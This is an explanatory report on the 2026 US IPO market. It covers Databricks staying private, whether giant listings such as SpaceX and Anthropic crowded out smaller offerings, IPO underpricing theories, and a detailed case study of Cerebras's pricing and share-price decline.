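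Public investors might well have paid as much for Databricks as private investors did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, compared Databricks' multiple of 27 times revenue with about 23 for its listed rival Snowflake, but warned that the Snowflake figure used the past year's revenue, not a run-rate. Tunguz (2026) put Snowflake's annualised revenue at roughly $5.3 billion in June, which lowers its multiple to about 22. Databricks was growing by 80% a year and Snowflake by 34%, which could justify the higher multiple for Databricks.

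The fourth premise is the hardest to test, though Ghodsi has given some support for it. The Next Web reports that he wanted to avoid what happened to newly listed technology companies in 2022, when their share prices collapsed and they had to put margins ahead of growth. The AI products that Databricks wanted to expand were now putting pressure on its margins. As a listed company, it would have had to explain those margins every quarter to investors who could sell their shares immediately. That is a good reason to stay private for a while, but it would apply in any year in which the company chose growth over profit.

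Ghodsi himself made the main argument against waiting. In the passage transcribed as *Ali Ghodsi on IPO*, he said that Databricks was almost trying to build a trading system for its roughly 14,000 current and former employees, when one already existed: "It's called the public markets." The cost of waiting therefore falls mostly on people who did not make the decision. They have been lucky so far because the valuation has kept rising. If it falls before an IPO, those who could not sell in a tender offer will have lost money because of the delay.

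His argument shows that Databricks could wait, but it is less convincing that 2026 was a terrible year for a company with its growth to go public. His premises better support calling it an unnecessary one.

### What a lower IPO price would have cost

If public investors had valued Databricks at Snowflake's multiple of 22, it would have been worth about $153 billion in August, roughly 20% less than in its private round. Even at that valuation, an IPO would give away less of the company than a founder might fear.

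In a simplified example where Databricks had 1.85 billion shares before the August round and the $190 billion valuation includes the new money, each share is worth $100. The company raises $5 billion either way.

| | Private round | IPO priced 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $100 | $80 |
| New shares | 50 million | 62.5 million |
| Total shares afterwards | 1,900 million | 1,912.5 million |
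| New investors' stake | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Valuation at that price | $190bn | $153bn |

At the lower price, the existing owners give up an extra 0.6 percentage points of the company. If the business is worth $190 billion including the new cash, each share is worth $99.35 after the IPO instead of $100. The existing owners lose 0.65%, or about $1.2 billion across all their shares, before the banks' fee, and the new investors gain the same amount.

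Dilution is small here because $5 billion is small relative to Databricks' value. If Databricks had needed $50 billion, new investors would have received 25% of the company in the IPO instead of 21% in the private round, and the existing owners would have lost about 5%. A company that spends as heavily as xAI has much more reason to worry about the price of the shares it sells.

The lower price would hurt employees who wanted to sell. Someone with 1,000 shares would get $80,000 instead of $100,000, a loss of 20% rather than 0.65%. The paper wealth of those who kept their shares would also fall by 20%, even though the business had not changed. The lower price probably matters more to a chief executive than dilution does, because it affects how staff feel about their pay.

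The two prices aren't quite comparable, though, because private investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold cheaply. Because of that protection, $100 for a preferred share may correspond to a lower price for the ordinary shares that employees own and an IPO would sell. This difference in share type explains part of a 20% gap between a private valuation and an IPO price.

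### Databricks' plans in December

In June Ghodsi reportedly told investors in private that a listing could come as early as 2027, but he has since become vaguer in public. In August he told CNBC that going public now would be "too much distraction". By November the election was over and both SpaceX and Anthropic had listed, which largely removed two of the obstacles he had named in the summer. That month he told the *All-In* podcast that AI was in a transition period with "just too much up and down", a new reason with no obvious end date.

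*Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 20 November that Databricks was in early talks to raise several billion dollars more in private funding at a valuation of about $225 billion, though the terms could still change. Ghodsi put growth at 70% to 80% a year, perhaps slightly slower than August's figure of "over 80%".

The Journal still called Databricks a candidate for a near-term listing, and the company could prepare one. But Ghodsi said in December 2024 that the earliest date was "sometime next year", and that date has stayed about a year away since. Another round at $225 billion would give Databricks even less need to list in 2027.

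## Choosing a date near a giant offering

Databricks could avoid listing near the giants in 2026 because it didn't need cash. A smaller company that does want an IPO can list before the next giant, wait until the giant has listed, or postpone until the following year. The best choice depends partly on whether a giant IPO takes money from the offerings around it or brings more money to them, and people in the market disagreed about that all year.

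| Company | First day of trading | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 12 June 2026 | $75.0bn |
| SK hynix | Week of 6 July 2026 | $26.5bn |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | $81.3bn |
| OpenAI | Not listed, planned for 2027 | Not known |

SpaceX priced its shares on 11 June, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's SpaceX kicks off mega IPO wave with $75 billion haul* (2026). Anthropic priced on 18 November, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls this the largest IPO on record, which is true only without the extra shares that SpaceX's underwriters bought, which raised SpaceX's total to $86.2 billion.

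SK hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker that was not among January's three giants, had a larger offering than any US IPO before SpaceX's. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had taken steps towards a listing by June, then delayed it.

### How much notice a smaller company gets

SpaceX published its prospectus in the week of 18 May, about three weeks before it priced. In practice, only companies that had already filed publicly, or were about to, could list before SpaceX. If a company with a confidential filing had published it on 20 May, the SEC's 15-day rule would have kept it from starting a roadshow until 4 June. A roadshow of one to two weeks would have ended between 11 and 18 June.

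Anthropic was harder to plan around because its expected listing date moved. At the end of August, when reports suggested it could list as early as late September, *Anthropic超级IPO在即，美国IPO市场掀起“抢跑潮* described companies hurrying to list first. Doug Adams of Citigroup expected at least six of them to raise over $1 billion each between Labor Day and the November midterms. By October the press was reporting a November date for Anthropic, but the company had still not said when it would file.

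### Three ways a giant could crowd out other companies

Phil Haslett of EquityZen argued in January that one giant IPO replaces "10 or 20" ordinary ones. He told The Daily Upside that fund managers would have to make zero-sum choices, which made the order of deals as important as market conditions. *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (Stanford, 2026), a PitchBook note from March, describes a similar concern. Together, the arguments are that giant IPOs could crowd out others by taking up investors' money and attention and the banks' capacity.

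If a fund has $1 billion for new technology shares and puts $400 million into SpaceX, it has $600 million left for all other offerings. Stanford expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic together to raise about as much as all US venture-backed IPOs had raised in the previous decade.

SpaceX's $75 billion offering was small relative to the US stock market. Cambridge Associates cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $600 billion in share sales of all kinds in 2026, which is less than 1% of the value of US shares. That implies a market worth more than $60 trillion, so SpaceX's offering was at most 0.125% of it. A fund manager can also raise money for SpaceX shares by selling Microsoft shares instead of skipping another IPO.

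Haslett's claim could be true even if money is not scarce across the market. At the 2025 average of $218 million, 10 to 20 IPOs would raise $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion, or 3% to 6% of what SpaceX raised. He would be right if that small share of SpaceX's money would otherwise have gone into smaller offerings. The effect on the number of listings would still be large, since 20 is a tenth of the IPOs Renaissance Capital counted in 2025.

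Individual investors reportedly asked for more than $100 billion of SpaceX stock and received about 20% of the offering, or $15 billion. Some of those orders were surely inflated, as orders for BitGo shares seem to have been, but the other unfilled orders left investors with money to put elsewhere.

Analysts at investment funds have time to study only so many prospectuses. 杨 reports that Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley found it harder to interest buyers in small and mid-sized companies with no link to AI infrastructure, aerospace or defence. J.D. Moriarty of Bank of America said the bank would advise small companies to be more careful, because investors had so many large deals available that they might well ignore a small one. This advice is more credible than most of what bankers say about the IPO market, because a bank that tells a client to wait also delays its own fee.

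**Bank capacity.** Stanford thought the giants would strain underwriters, noting that Alibaba's $22 billion IPO in 2014 had six lead underwriters. Goldman Sachs's workload is a useful test because Renaissance Capital lists the bank as SpaceX's lead underwriter. Goldman also led the IPO of the gas-engine maker INNIO, which raised $2.4 billion the week before SpaceX priced, and was the lead for Bending Spoons, an Italian owner of apps and websites that filed publicly the same week SpaceX priced. The property-software company Entrata had filed with Goldman two weeks earlier.

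Those are large clients, and Goldman may have neglected smaller ones. But the smallest offerings mostly use other banks, such as Eddid Securities and Network 1, so a staff shortage at Goldman would hardly affect them. This channel has the least evidence of the three.

### How a giant could help

Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital made the opposite argument in October. He told Chittum (2026), in *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?*, that when investors profit from IPOs, "they begin to put that money back into work on future deals." He thought a successful Anthropic IPO could help other companies well into 2027.

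Stanford's note also included a hopeful scenario, in which strong debuts for OpenAI and Anthropic would show that public investors were willing to back companies with heavy losses, and others would then file. As a warning that a failed offering could deter other companies, he cited WeWork, the office-rental company that cancelled its IPO in September 2019. Listings slowed to a halt over the next few months, although Covid-19 soon gave companies another reason to wait.

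Lowry and Schwert's *IPO Market Cycles* (2002) found, using decades of US data, that more companies go public after periods of high first-day returns. It attributed the link mainly to good news that emerges while companies are preparing to list, which raises their first-day returns and encourages other companies to go public. On this account, a giant's strong debut and the listings that follow it may have a common cause, and the debut itself may do little to encourage those listings.

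Kennedy's mechanism also depends on the profits lasting. SpaceX closed its first day up 19%, giving buyers of its $75 billion of shares a paper gain of about $14 billion. By the following Tuesday the stock was 49% above the offer price and the gain was about $37 billion. By the end of August it was less than 5% above the offer price and the gain was under $4 billion. Investors who sold in June had money to reinvest, but those who bought at the peak had losses.

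By mid-November the ten largest US IPOs of 2026 were trading an average of 20.5% below their offer prices, according to *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko* (Stenlund, 2026). Investors therefore had few profits from earlier IPOs to reinvest in the weeks before Anthropic listed. Anthropic's shares then rose 17% on their first day, creating about $14 billion in new profits, though the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day.

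### Before and after SpaceX

If SpaceX crowded out other companies, fewer should have listed around its debut. The table below uses Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* and leaves out SPACs, direct listings and SpaceX. The technology column is a judgement based on each company's business, and it includes the scooter-rental app Lime, which others might leave out.

| Week of | Company IPOs | In technology | Raising $100m or more | Proceeds |
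|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 7 | 3 | 5 | $10.0bn |
| 18 May | 1 | 0 | 1 | $0.4bn |
| 25 May | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 June | 5 | 2 | 5 | $5.5bn |
| 8 June (SpaceX) | 4 | 0 | 4 | $1.6bn |
| 15 June | 3 | 0 | 1 | $0.5bn |
| 22 June | 3 | 1 | 2 | $1.2bn |
| 29 June | 3 | 2 | 3 | $2.2bn |

Whether more companies listed before or after SpaceX's IPO depends on how many weeks are counted. Six listed in the three weeks before it and nine in the three weeks after, the opposite of what crowding out would produce. Over four weeks, the order reverses, with 13 before and 10 or 11 after. The extra week before, that of 11 May, adds the chipmaker Cerebras and six others, while the extra week after, that of 6 July, adds SK hynix and at most one other. The number of technology IPOs changed little in either case, from two to three over three weeks and from five to four or five over four weeks.

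Crowding out might instead show up in the price. Six companies raised $100 million or more in the three weeks before SpaceX's offering, and six did so in the three weeks after. The first group sold shares at an average of 7% above the midpoint of their price ranges, while the second group sold at the midpoint on average. The second group's shares rose more on the first day, by an average of about 22%, compared with 14% for the first group. This is the pattern one would expect if companies had to offer a discount to get noticed, as Stanford had warned. But with only six companies in each group, one can change the result. Without ITG, a broadband engineering firm that priced 22% below its midpoint, the second group would have averaged 4% above the midpoint.

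Some companies seem to have hurried. No company IPOs priced in the holiday week of 25 May, but Renaissance Capital (2026) reported that seven companies had started marketing IPOs for the following week, hoping to raise $4.7 billion. That tied the busiest week since 2021 for deals of at least $100 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). Five companies priced that week and raised $5.5 billion, more than all seven had sought.

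The monthly figures show a much sharper change. Renaissance Capital reported that 13 companies went public in May, close to the ten-year average of 15. Eight did in July, against an average of 20. The July shortfall of 12 fits Haslett's range of 10 to 20 only if SpaceX and SK hynix caused all of it. Renaissance Capital blamed fears about AI spending and the Iran war instead.

The quarterly figures fit Haslett's estimate less well. Renaissance Capital (2026) counted 48 IPOs in the second quarter, including SpaceX, up from 35 in the first. If SpaceX had displaced 10 to 20 other IPOs that quarter, there would have been 57 to 67 without it, compared with about 50 a quarter in 2025. That is possible, but it would have been an exceptionally busy spring. Stanford had expected little activity before the second half of the year, but roughly the opposite happened.

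There is also no clear sign that SpaceX's debut prompted other companies to file. In the three weeks before its debut week, 19 other companies made their first public filings with the SEC, compared with 17 in the three weeks after. Renaissance Capital classified five in each group as technology companies. Three weeks is too short for a company to draft a prospectus from scratch in response, but companies with a finished draft under review could have published it quickly if the debut had changed their minds.

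### Before and after Anthropic

Technology companies had almost stopped listing by the time Anthropic arrived. Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* counted nine IPOs in October, seven of them in biopharma, so at most two were in technology. The first three companies due to list in November were all in health care.

The best direct evidence of crowding out comes from this period. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters report from 22 October, cites two people familiar with the matter who said other companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for big investors' attention and money. Their account at least describes what issuers were thinking, which can't be learned from a count of IPOs.

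The same report gives several other reasons for the autumn's delays and withdrawals. Interest rates had risen, shares and bonds of AI data-centre operators had fallen sharply, and comments from SEC staff had partly held up Nscale, an AI infrastructure provider. A company that would have received a poor price anyway has little to lose by saying it is waiting for Anthropic.

It is too early to compare this with the weeks after Anthropic's debut. A company that was encouraged by the first-day price and published its filing on 19 November could not have started its roadshow before 4 December, and Thanksgiving fell in between.

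### War, interest rates and AI shares

The giants were not the only things that changed in 2026, and the other changes often came at the same time.

Only 35 companies listed in the first quarter, the fewest since early 2024, and no giant had listed yet. Kiplinger's *Cerebras IPO* attributes the slow start to worries about private credit, a general retreat from risk and the Iran war, which began at the end of February. In Garfinkle's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could be 3 of the biggest venture-backed IPOs* (2026), Stanford said the war was raising energy prices and pushing investors away from risky technology companies.

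SpaceX could still have caused some of the first-quarter weakness, because companies react to a giant offering before it happens. In February, Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Mega IPO Redraws 2026 Road Map for Listing Hopefuls* (2026) reported that other candidates did not welcome SpaceX's plans. These early reactions make crowding out hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame a giant offering for a slow month before, during or after the listing.

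AI share prices complicate the comparison more, since they fell soon after SpaceX listed and again before Anthropic did. Renaissance Capital's index of newly listed companies lost 14% in July while the S&P 500 was flat. Interest rates added to the pressure later in the year, since higher rates hurt young technology companies most. Renaissance Capital's concerns by then included a 19-year high in bond yields and renewed rate increases.

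A comparison with biotech partly separates these causes. Biotech companies faced the same giant offerings, war and interest rates but kept listing, so a giant offering does not prevent all other companies from listing, even in the same week. Parabilis, a cancer-drug developer, priced in the same week as SpaceX. According to Renaissance Capital, it raised $670 million by selling more shares than planned at a price above its range, and its shares rose 58% on the first day. The following week's best debut was also by a drug developer.

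Specialist funds buy many of the biotech IPOs and were probably never going to spend that money on SpaceX, so crowding out could still affect companies that share the giants' investors. *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) found a similar effect in a study of 254 IPOs in emerging markets. After an IPO, shares that tended to move with the new stock fell relative to other shares. The effect was stronger when the IPO was large and in markets more closed to foreign investors, so it would probably be smaller in the United States.

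That fits 2026, when AI companies did badly and biotech companies did not, but a loss of confidence in AI would also explain the difference. Software companies were already in trouble before any giant listed, and the first sizable software IPO came only in June. The giants may have made a bad autumn for technology IPOs somewhat worse, but AI share prices and interest rates explain more of it.

### What index funds have to buy

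A giant also affects other shares through stock indexes such as the S&P 500. An index fund holds the shares in an index in proportion to their weights, so when a company joins, the fund has to buy it whatever the price. Unless new money is coming in, the fund pays by selling a little of its other holdings. Managers who choose their own shares but compare their results with an index are under some of the same pressure to buy, because they fall behind if they skip a giant that does well.

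Indexes normally have entry requirements, which can cover how long a stock has traded, how many of its shares the public can buy and whether the company makes a profit. Before SpaceX listed, Cambridge Associates wrote that index providers had waived some of these requirements for the giants or were likely to. Faster entry means index funds must buy sooner, when few shares are available. SpaceX's float, the part of the company that can trade freely, was only about 5% after the IPO.

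The size of the effect depends on whether the index counts only the float. Suppose US shares are worth $60 trillion and index funds own 20% of them, or $12 trillion. SpaceX joins at a value of $1.75 trillion:

Float only: 5% × $1.75 trillion = $87.5 billion, of which the funds want 20%, or $17.5 billion

Whole company: 20% × $1.75 trillion = $350 billion

The second figure is four times the value of all the shares that can trade (the float), which is why indexes usually count only the float. In the first case, the funds sell about 0.15% of their other holdings. If they owned $400 million of a company worth $2 billion, they would sell about $580,000 of its shares, which would have little effect on the company. A company that is going public isn't in the index yet, so index funds have none of its shares to sell.

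The effect grows as lock-ups end. In this example, if every SpaceX share could eventually trade, the funds would have to buy about $330 billion more, spread over months or years. Renaissance Capital expected the first release of SpaceX insiders' shares about two months after the June debut. Such releases add supply without a new IPO, so a company planning around the giants should check those dates too.

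Some investors worry about the total supply of shares. Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) explains that share buybacks had for years reduced the number of shares investors had to absorb, and that the giant listings were reversing this. Analysts warned that such shifts had often come before a weak market. If they are right, the giants hurt smaller issuers mainly by lowering share prices across the market, and moving an IPO by a few weeks would not avoid that.

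### Before, after or next year

Going first lets a company sell while investors still have uncommitted money and market conditions are known. The advertising-software company Liftoff Mobile filed in January to raise $711 million at a $5.5 billion valuation, then postponed in early February when software shares fell. It returned the week before SpaceX priced and raised $437 million at a $4.3 billion valuation, according to Renaissance Capital. That valuation was 22% lower, but the offering priced above its new range and the shares rose 24% on the first day.

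杨 reports that 14 sizeable companies listed in the month before SpaceX and that their shares had lost a weighted average of 9.5% by late August. Large offerings count for more in that average. The weekly figures include 15 IPOs of at least $100 million from about the same period, and the five largest raised three-quarters of the money. Four of those five depended on AI, data centres, the power data centres use, or quantum computing, so the loss may have more to do with those sectors than with rushing to list before SpaceX.

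A company that waits until a giant has listed can see how investors responded and avoid listing in the same week. Bending Spoons filed publicly as SpaceX was pricing and sold shares three weeks later. The offering priced above its range and raised $1.7 billion, and the shares rose 40% on their first day, according to Renaissance Capital. But another large offering, by SK hynix, followed the next week. SK hynix had already filed when Bending Spoons listed, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). AI shares fell in the same month.

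For a technology company that is ready to list, the evidence supports avoiding the giant's roadshow and first days of trading, when attention is scarcest, but not waiting a whole season. Suppose a company wants to sell $200 million of shares. If competing with a giant cuts its price by 5%, it raises $10 million less. If it waits and the shares of newly listed companies fall by 14%, as they did in July, it raises $28 million less. Shares could just as well rise, so waiting doesn't lose money on average, but market swings are likely to matter more to the company than the discount.

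Delaying an IPO until 2027 makes more sense for a company that has cash and expects a better market than for one that only wants to avoid the giants. OpenAI plans to list that year, and a standard 180-day lock-up at Anthropic would end around 18 May. A company that waits might gain if Kennedy is right that Anthropic's success will last into the new year, but its investors and employees would wait longer for their money, and it would have to update its accounts.

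## Setting the price, and whether it held: Cerebras and the largest listings

Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed four weeks before SpaceX, sold its shares at $185 each on 13 May 2026. They closed at $311.07 on their first day of trading and at $100.99 on 16 November. The offer price was much too low judged by the first close, but much too high judged by the November one.

### How an order book becomes a price

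Underwriters collect several kinds of orders. Some investors ask for a fixed number of shares at whatever the final price is. Others set a maximum price, or vary the number of shares with the price, asking for 500,000 at $18 but only 200,000 at $20. The underwriters add up the orders to see how many shares they could sell at each price.

Pellbrook, the invented company from earlier, sold 10 million shares at $20. Suppose investors had ordered 40 million shares at $20, 18 million at $23 and 10 million at $25. If every order is real, $25 is the highest price at which all the shares sell. But if a third of the shares ordered at $25 are padding, only about 6.7 million have real buyers, and the underwriters are left with the other 3.3 million. So the bank recommends a lower price. It also considers who placed the orders, because a pension fund that usually holds for years is more useful to Pellbrook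 than a hedge fund that will sell on the first day.

Padding also makes the ratio of orders to shares a poor predictor of first-day returns. Quartz (2026) reported orders for more than 20 times the Cerebras shares available, and the stock rose 68%. BitGo's offering was about 13 times oversubscribed, and its stock rose 2.7%. Ehsan (2026) describes a Korean AI infrastructure company whose stock fell 32% even though retail investors had oversubscribed its IPO 400 times.

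### Why new shares are usually cheap

The average US IPO since 1980 has risen a little under 20% on its first day, according to Ritter's *IPO Statistics*. Economists call this underpricing. If banks were simply making mistakes, they would price too high about as often as too low, so a gap that has lasted for decades needs another explanation.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt argued in 1989 that the discount pays investors for information. A fund that would pay $25 has no reason to admit it if the only result is a higher price. Banks therefore reward candid funds with large allocations and raise the price only part of the way towards what those funds would pay. This fits the evidence that companies that price above their range tend to have the largest first-day gains. But it doesn't explain why banks also adjust only partly to public news, such as a rising stock market, which investors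 don't need to be paid to reveal.

Kevin Rock's 1986 theory is about investors who can't tell good offerings from bad ones. Suppose one of them orders $1,000 of shares in each of two IPOs, and the first then rises 20% while the second falls 10%. Better-informed funds crowd into the first, so this investor gets only $200 of it but the full $1,000 of the second, gaining $40 and losing $100. Such investors will keep buying only if IPOs are underpriced on average. But US banks place most of the shares with professional funds, which ought to be the informed ones, and a discount that merely lets the others break even should be far smaller than the one at Cerebras.

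A less flattering theory is that banks use cheap shares to do favours for investors, who return part of their profit as trading commissions. The banks' percentage fee should discourage this. At Cerebras it was 2.35%, so underpricing by a dollar a share cost the banks 2.35 cents a share. They would still gain if investors returned more than 2.35 cents of each dollar of profit. However, Chris Muscarella and Michael Vetsuypens found in 1989 that when investment banks sold their own shares to the public, they underpriced them about as much as other companies' shares, even though there was no client company to short-change.

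### What Cerebras sells, and why it filed twice

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer as a single processor the size of a dinner plate, 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip. Data moves faster within a chip than between chips, and Cerebras (2026) claims in its prospectus that this design makes its systems up to 15 times faster than the leading alternatives for many workloads. The company sells its machines and, increasingly, rents out their computing power.

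Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024. *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, by Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg, reports that the US government then scrutinised Cerebras's relationship with G42, an Emirati firm that was both a backer and its main customer. That scrutiny explains the delay better than it explains the withdrawal. Cerebras withdrew the filing a year later, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, when it no longer urgently needed the IPO money and its prospectus was out of date.

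When Cerebras filed again in April 2026, most of its revenue still came from the United Arab Emirates. MicroVentures reports that G42's share of revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. But MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, supplied another 62%, so the two UAE customers together accounted for 86%.

The larger change was in two new contracts. In January 2026 Cerebras announced a deal with OpenAI, worth more than $20 billion, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, and in March it began a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI also received a warrant, the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a set price of almost nothing if it meets certain conditions. In effect, Cerebras had offered its biggest new customer a large discount, payable in stock. At $185 each, those shares were worth $6.2 billion, or about 30% of a $20 billion contract.

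The accounts had improved in one way and worsened in another. The net income and the adjusted figures in the last row come from Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Gross profit (revenue less direct costs) | 122.7 | 199.1 |
| Research and development | 158.2 | 243.3 |
| Net income | -481.6 | 237.8 |
| Adjusted net income | -21.8 | -75.7 |

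Revenue grew 76%, but research spending alone exceeded gross profit in both years. The 2025 profit came from a one-time, non-cash gain of $363.3 million, which Cerebras recorded when an obligation connected with G42 ended. Excluding that gain and employees' stock pay, the loss more than tripled. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gave the 2025 profit as $87.9 million, which is probably only the portion belonging to ordinary shareholders.

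### From $120 to $185

In March, Bloomberg's sources expected an offering of about $2 billion. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026) records how the terms later changed.

| Stage | Shares | Price | Proceeds at the midpoint or final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 28 million | $115 to $125 | $3.36bn |
| Revised range, 11 May | 30 million | $150 to $160 | $4.65bn |
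| Offer price, 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55bn |

The final price was 54% above the middle of the first range. Based on the 215.1 million shares in the prospectus, that price valued Cerebras at $39.8 billion, nearly five times its valuation in its private round the previous September. Renaissance Capital put the valuation at $54.9 billion, which must also include most of the shares Cerebras had promised to employees and OpenAI. The two valuations were 78 and 108 times the previous year's revenue.

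### The $3.8 billion left on the table

The money an issuer "leaves on the table" is the first-day gain per share times the number of shares sold:

($311.07 − $185.00) × 30 million = $3.78 billion

That is 68% of what Cerebras raised and 29 times what it paid the underwriters. At $311.07 a share, Cerebras could have raised the same $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares, which would have given new investors 8.8% of the company instead of 13.9%.

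The company almost certainly could not have sold all 30 million shares at the closing price, though. That price reflects only the last few trades of the day, while selling the whole offering means finding buyers for every share at once, including people who would pay much less. Some first-day demand also existed only because the offering was small and priced low. Funds that had received a fraction of their orders bought more in the market, and other buyers came because the price was rising.

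The gap also shrank quickly. The middle two prices below are approximate, because they come from reported percentage gains.

| Date | Share price | Gain or loss on the 30 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, first close | $311.07 | +$3.8bn |
| 15 May | About $279 | +$2.8bn |
| 12 August, before results | About $261 | +$2.3bn |
| 16 November | $100.99 | -$2.5bn |

Judged by November's closing price, Cerebras overcharged its first public investors by $2.5 billion. On 13 May the bankers could not have known the first-day or November closing price, but orders had already led them to raise the price range. A price of $220 would have brought in another $1.05 billion. If the stock had still closed at $311.07 on its first day, the return would have been 41%, about twice the long-run average. That suggests Cerebras could realistically have raised about $1 billion more.

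Companies seldom complain about this. Tim Loughran and Ritter suggested in 2002 that managers compare the result with what they had expected a few weeks earlier. At Cerebras, the existing owners' 185.1 million shares were worth $12 billion more at $185 than at the midpoint of the first price range, so they may not have minded much about another $3.8 billion. This explanation is plausible for founders, who go through an IPO once, but less convincing for the venture investors on the board, who have seen many.

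### From $311 to $101

The stock lost $210 between its first close and 16 November. It had fallen about $50 by 12 August, when Cerebras published its second-quarter results and the shares dropped 16%, or roughly another $42, in late trading. In *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors*, Rooprai and Cherney (2026) took the fall as a sign that investors would punish any slip by an expensive AI company.

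Whether Cerebras missed analysts' revenue forecast depends on how revenue is defined. Barchart gives total revenue of $180 million, below the $194 million analysts expected. Cerebras also reports "core" revenue, which excludes money it passes on and adds back the accounting cost of customers' warrants. Core revenue was $210 million, above the forecast.

The same thing happened in the third quarter. Total revenue was $210.8 million, below the $214.7 million analysts expected, while core revenue was above it at $230.9 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported a narrow miss, and Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) reported a comfortable beat. This time the shares rose almost 18% in late trading.

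So two similar sets of revenue figures moved the share price in opposite directions. The difference is partly explained by Cerebras also announcing Microsoft as a customer in November and raising its forecast for the year. The starting price probably mattered too, because investors who had paid $261 in August needed excellent news, whereas continued growth was enough for those considering the stock near $100. By November 16 the price had fallen back to about its level before the results. Weak results therefore explain the one-day fall in August but not the slide that followed.

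During that slide, the number of shares insiders could sell rose greatly. Cerebras had replaced the usual single lock-up date with a series of releases. The figures below are the maximum each release allowed.

| Date in 2026 | Shares newly free to sell |
|---|---|
| 14 and 15 May | 5.0 million |
| After first-quarter results | 27.7 million |
| 14 August | 36.4 million |
| 19 August to 16 September, in three steps | 43.8 million |
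| 30 September to 28 October, in three steps | 58.2 million |
| 9 November | All the rest |

Between mid-August and the end of October, insiders gained the right to sell up to 138.4 million shares, more than 4.5 times the number sold in the IPO. The schedule was in the prospectus, so investors should have allowed for it in May. But betting against a stock requires borrowing shares, and few were available in the early weeks, so optimists could set the price until the supply grew. The timing fits this explanation, but the share releases were too close together, and overlapped too much with other bad news, for anyone to measure their effect precisely.

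The staged schedule did help some employees. They could sell up to 2.5 million shares on the first day and, because the first close was more than 33% above the offer price, another 2.5 million on the second. Those who sold then got nearly three times the November price. Pau points out in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that employees who kept their shares did badly, and that the shares had fallen sharply even before the technology sell-off of 4 November.

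The sell-off in chip shares was the other large influence. On 11 November, Nvidia closed about 29% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). If Cerebras had fallen by the same 29% from its level after the August results, it would have been at about $155, but it was near $102. On that rough comparison, the chip sell-off accounts for a little over half of the decline since August. Its share is probably larger, because a small, unprofitable chipmaker's stock would be expected to swing more than Nvidia's. But the two stocks did not always move together. In the three trading days to 11 November, Cerebras rose 12.7% from around its low, while Nvidia fell 6.9%.

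A very high starting valuation lay behind all of these causes. Cerebras expects core revenue of about $950 million for 2026. Based on the share count at the IPO, its market value was 42 times that figure at the offer price, 70 times at the first close and 23 times on 16 November. The last multiple is close to that of the data-software company Snowflake in the summer. It is still high for a company that loses money, but justifying it no longer requires Cerebras to become one of the world's largest chipmakers.

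### How the other large offerings did

On 16 November, seven of the year's ten largest US IPOs, including SpaceX, were below their offer prices. Stenlund reported an average loss of 20.5% across the ten. Cerebras was down 45%, but if Stenlund's figure is a simple average, the other nine were still down by about 18% on average.

The table covers six offerings of more than $1 billion. It gives returns from the offer price because share prices can't be compared between companies. It leaves out SK hynix, whose shares already had a market price in Seoul. Sector labels and most of the later returns come from Renaissance Capital's *Stay Ahead of IPO Market Trends*.

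| Company | Sector | Proceeds | First-day return | Later return | Date of later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Technology | $5.55bn | +68% | -45% | 16 November |
| Madison Air | Industrials | $2.23bn | No figure | -8% | Probably early July |
| Fervo Energy | Energy | $1.89bn | +35% | +52% | 15 May |
| Bending Spoons | Technology | $1.68bn | +40% | +43% | Probably early July |
| Quantinuum | Technology | $1.68bn | No figure | -14% | Probably early July |
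| Arxis | Industrials | $1.13bn | +38% | +99% | Probably early July |

Renaissance Capital's list is undated but is probably from early July, because *Q3 2026 IPO Market Opens at Record Pace* (2026), written just after Bending Spoons listed, gives the same 43% gain for the company. Most of these returns are therefore out of date, since they predate the July fall in newly listed shares and the autumn sell-off.

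Three of the five companies other than Cerebras were well above their offer prices when last measured, and Cerebras was 41% above in August. By mid-November, most of the largest IPOs were below their offer prices. Prices seem to have fallen mainly in the second half of the year, so first-day returns gave little warning of the decline.

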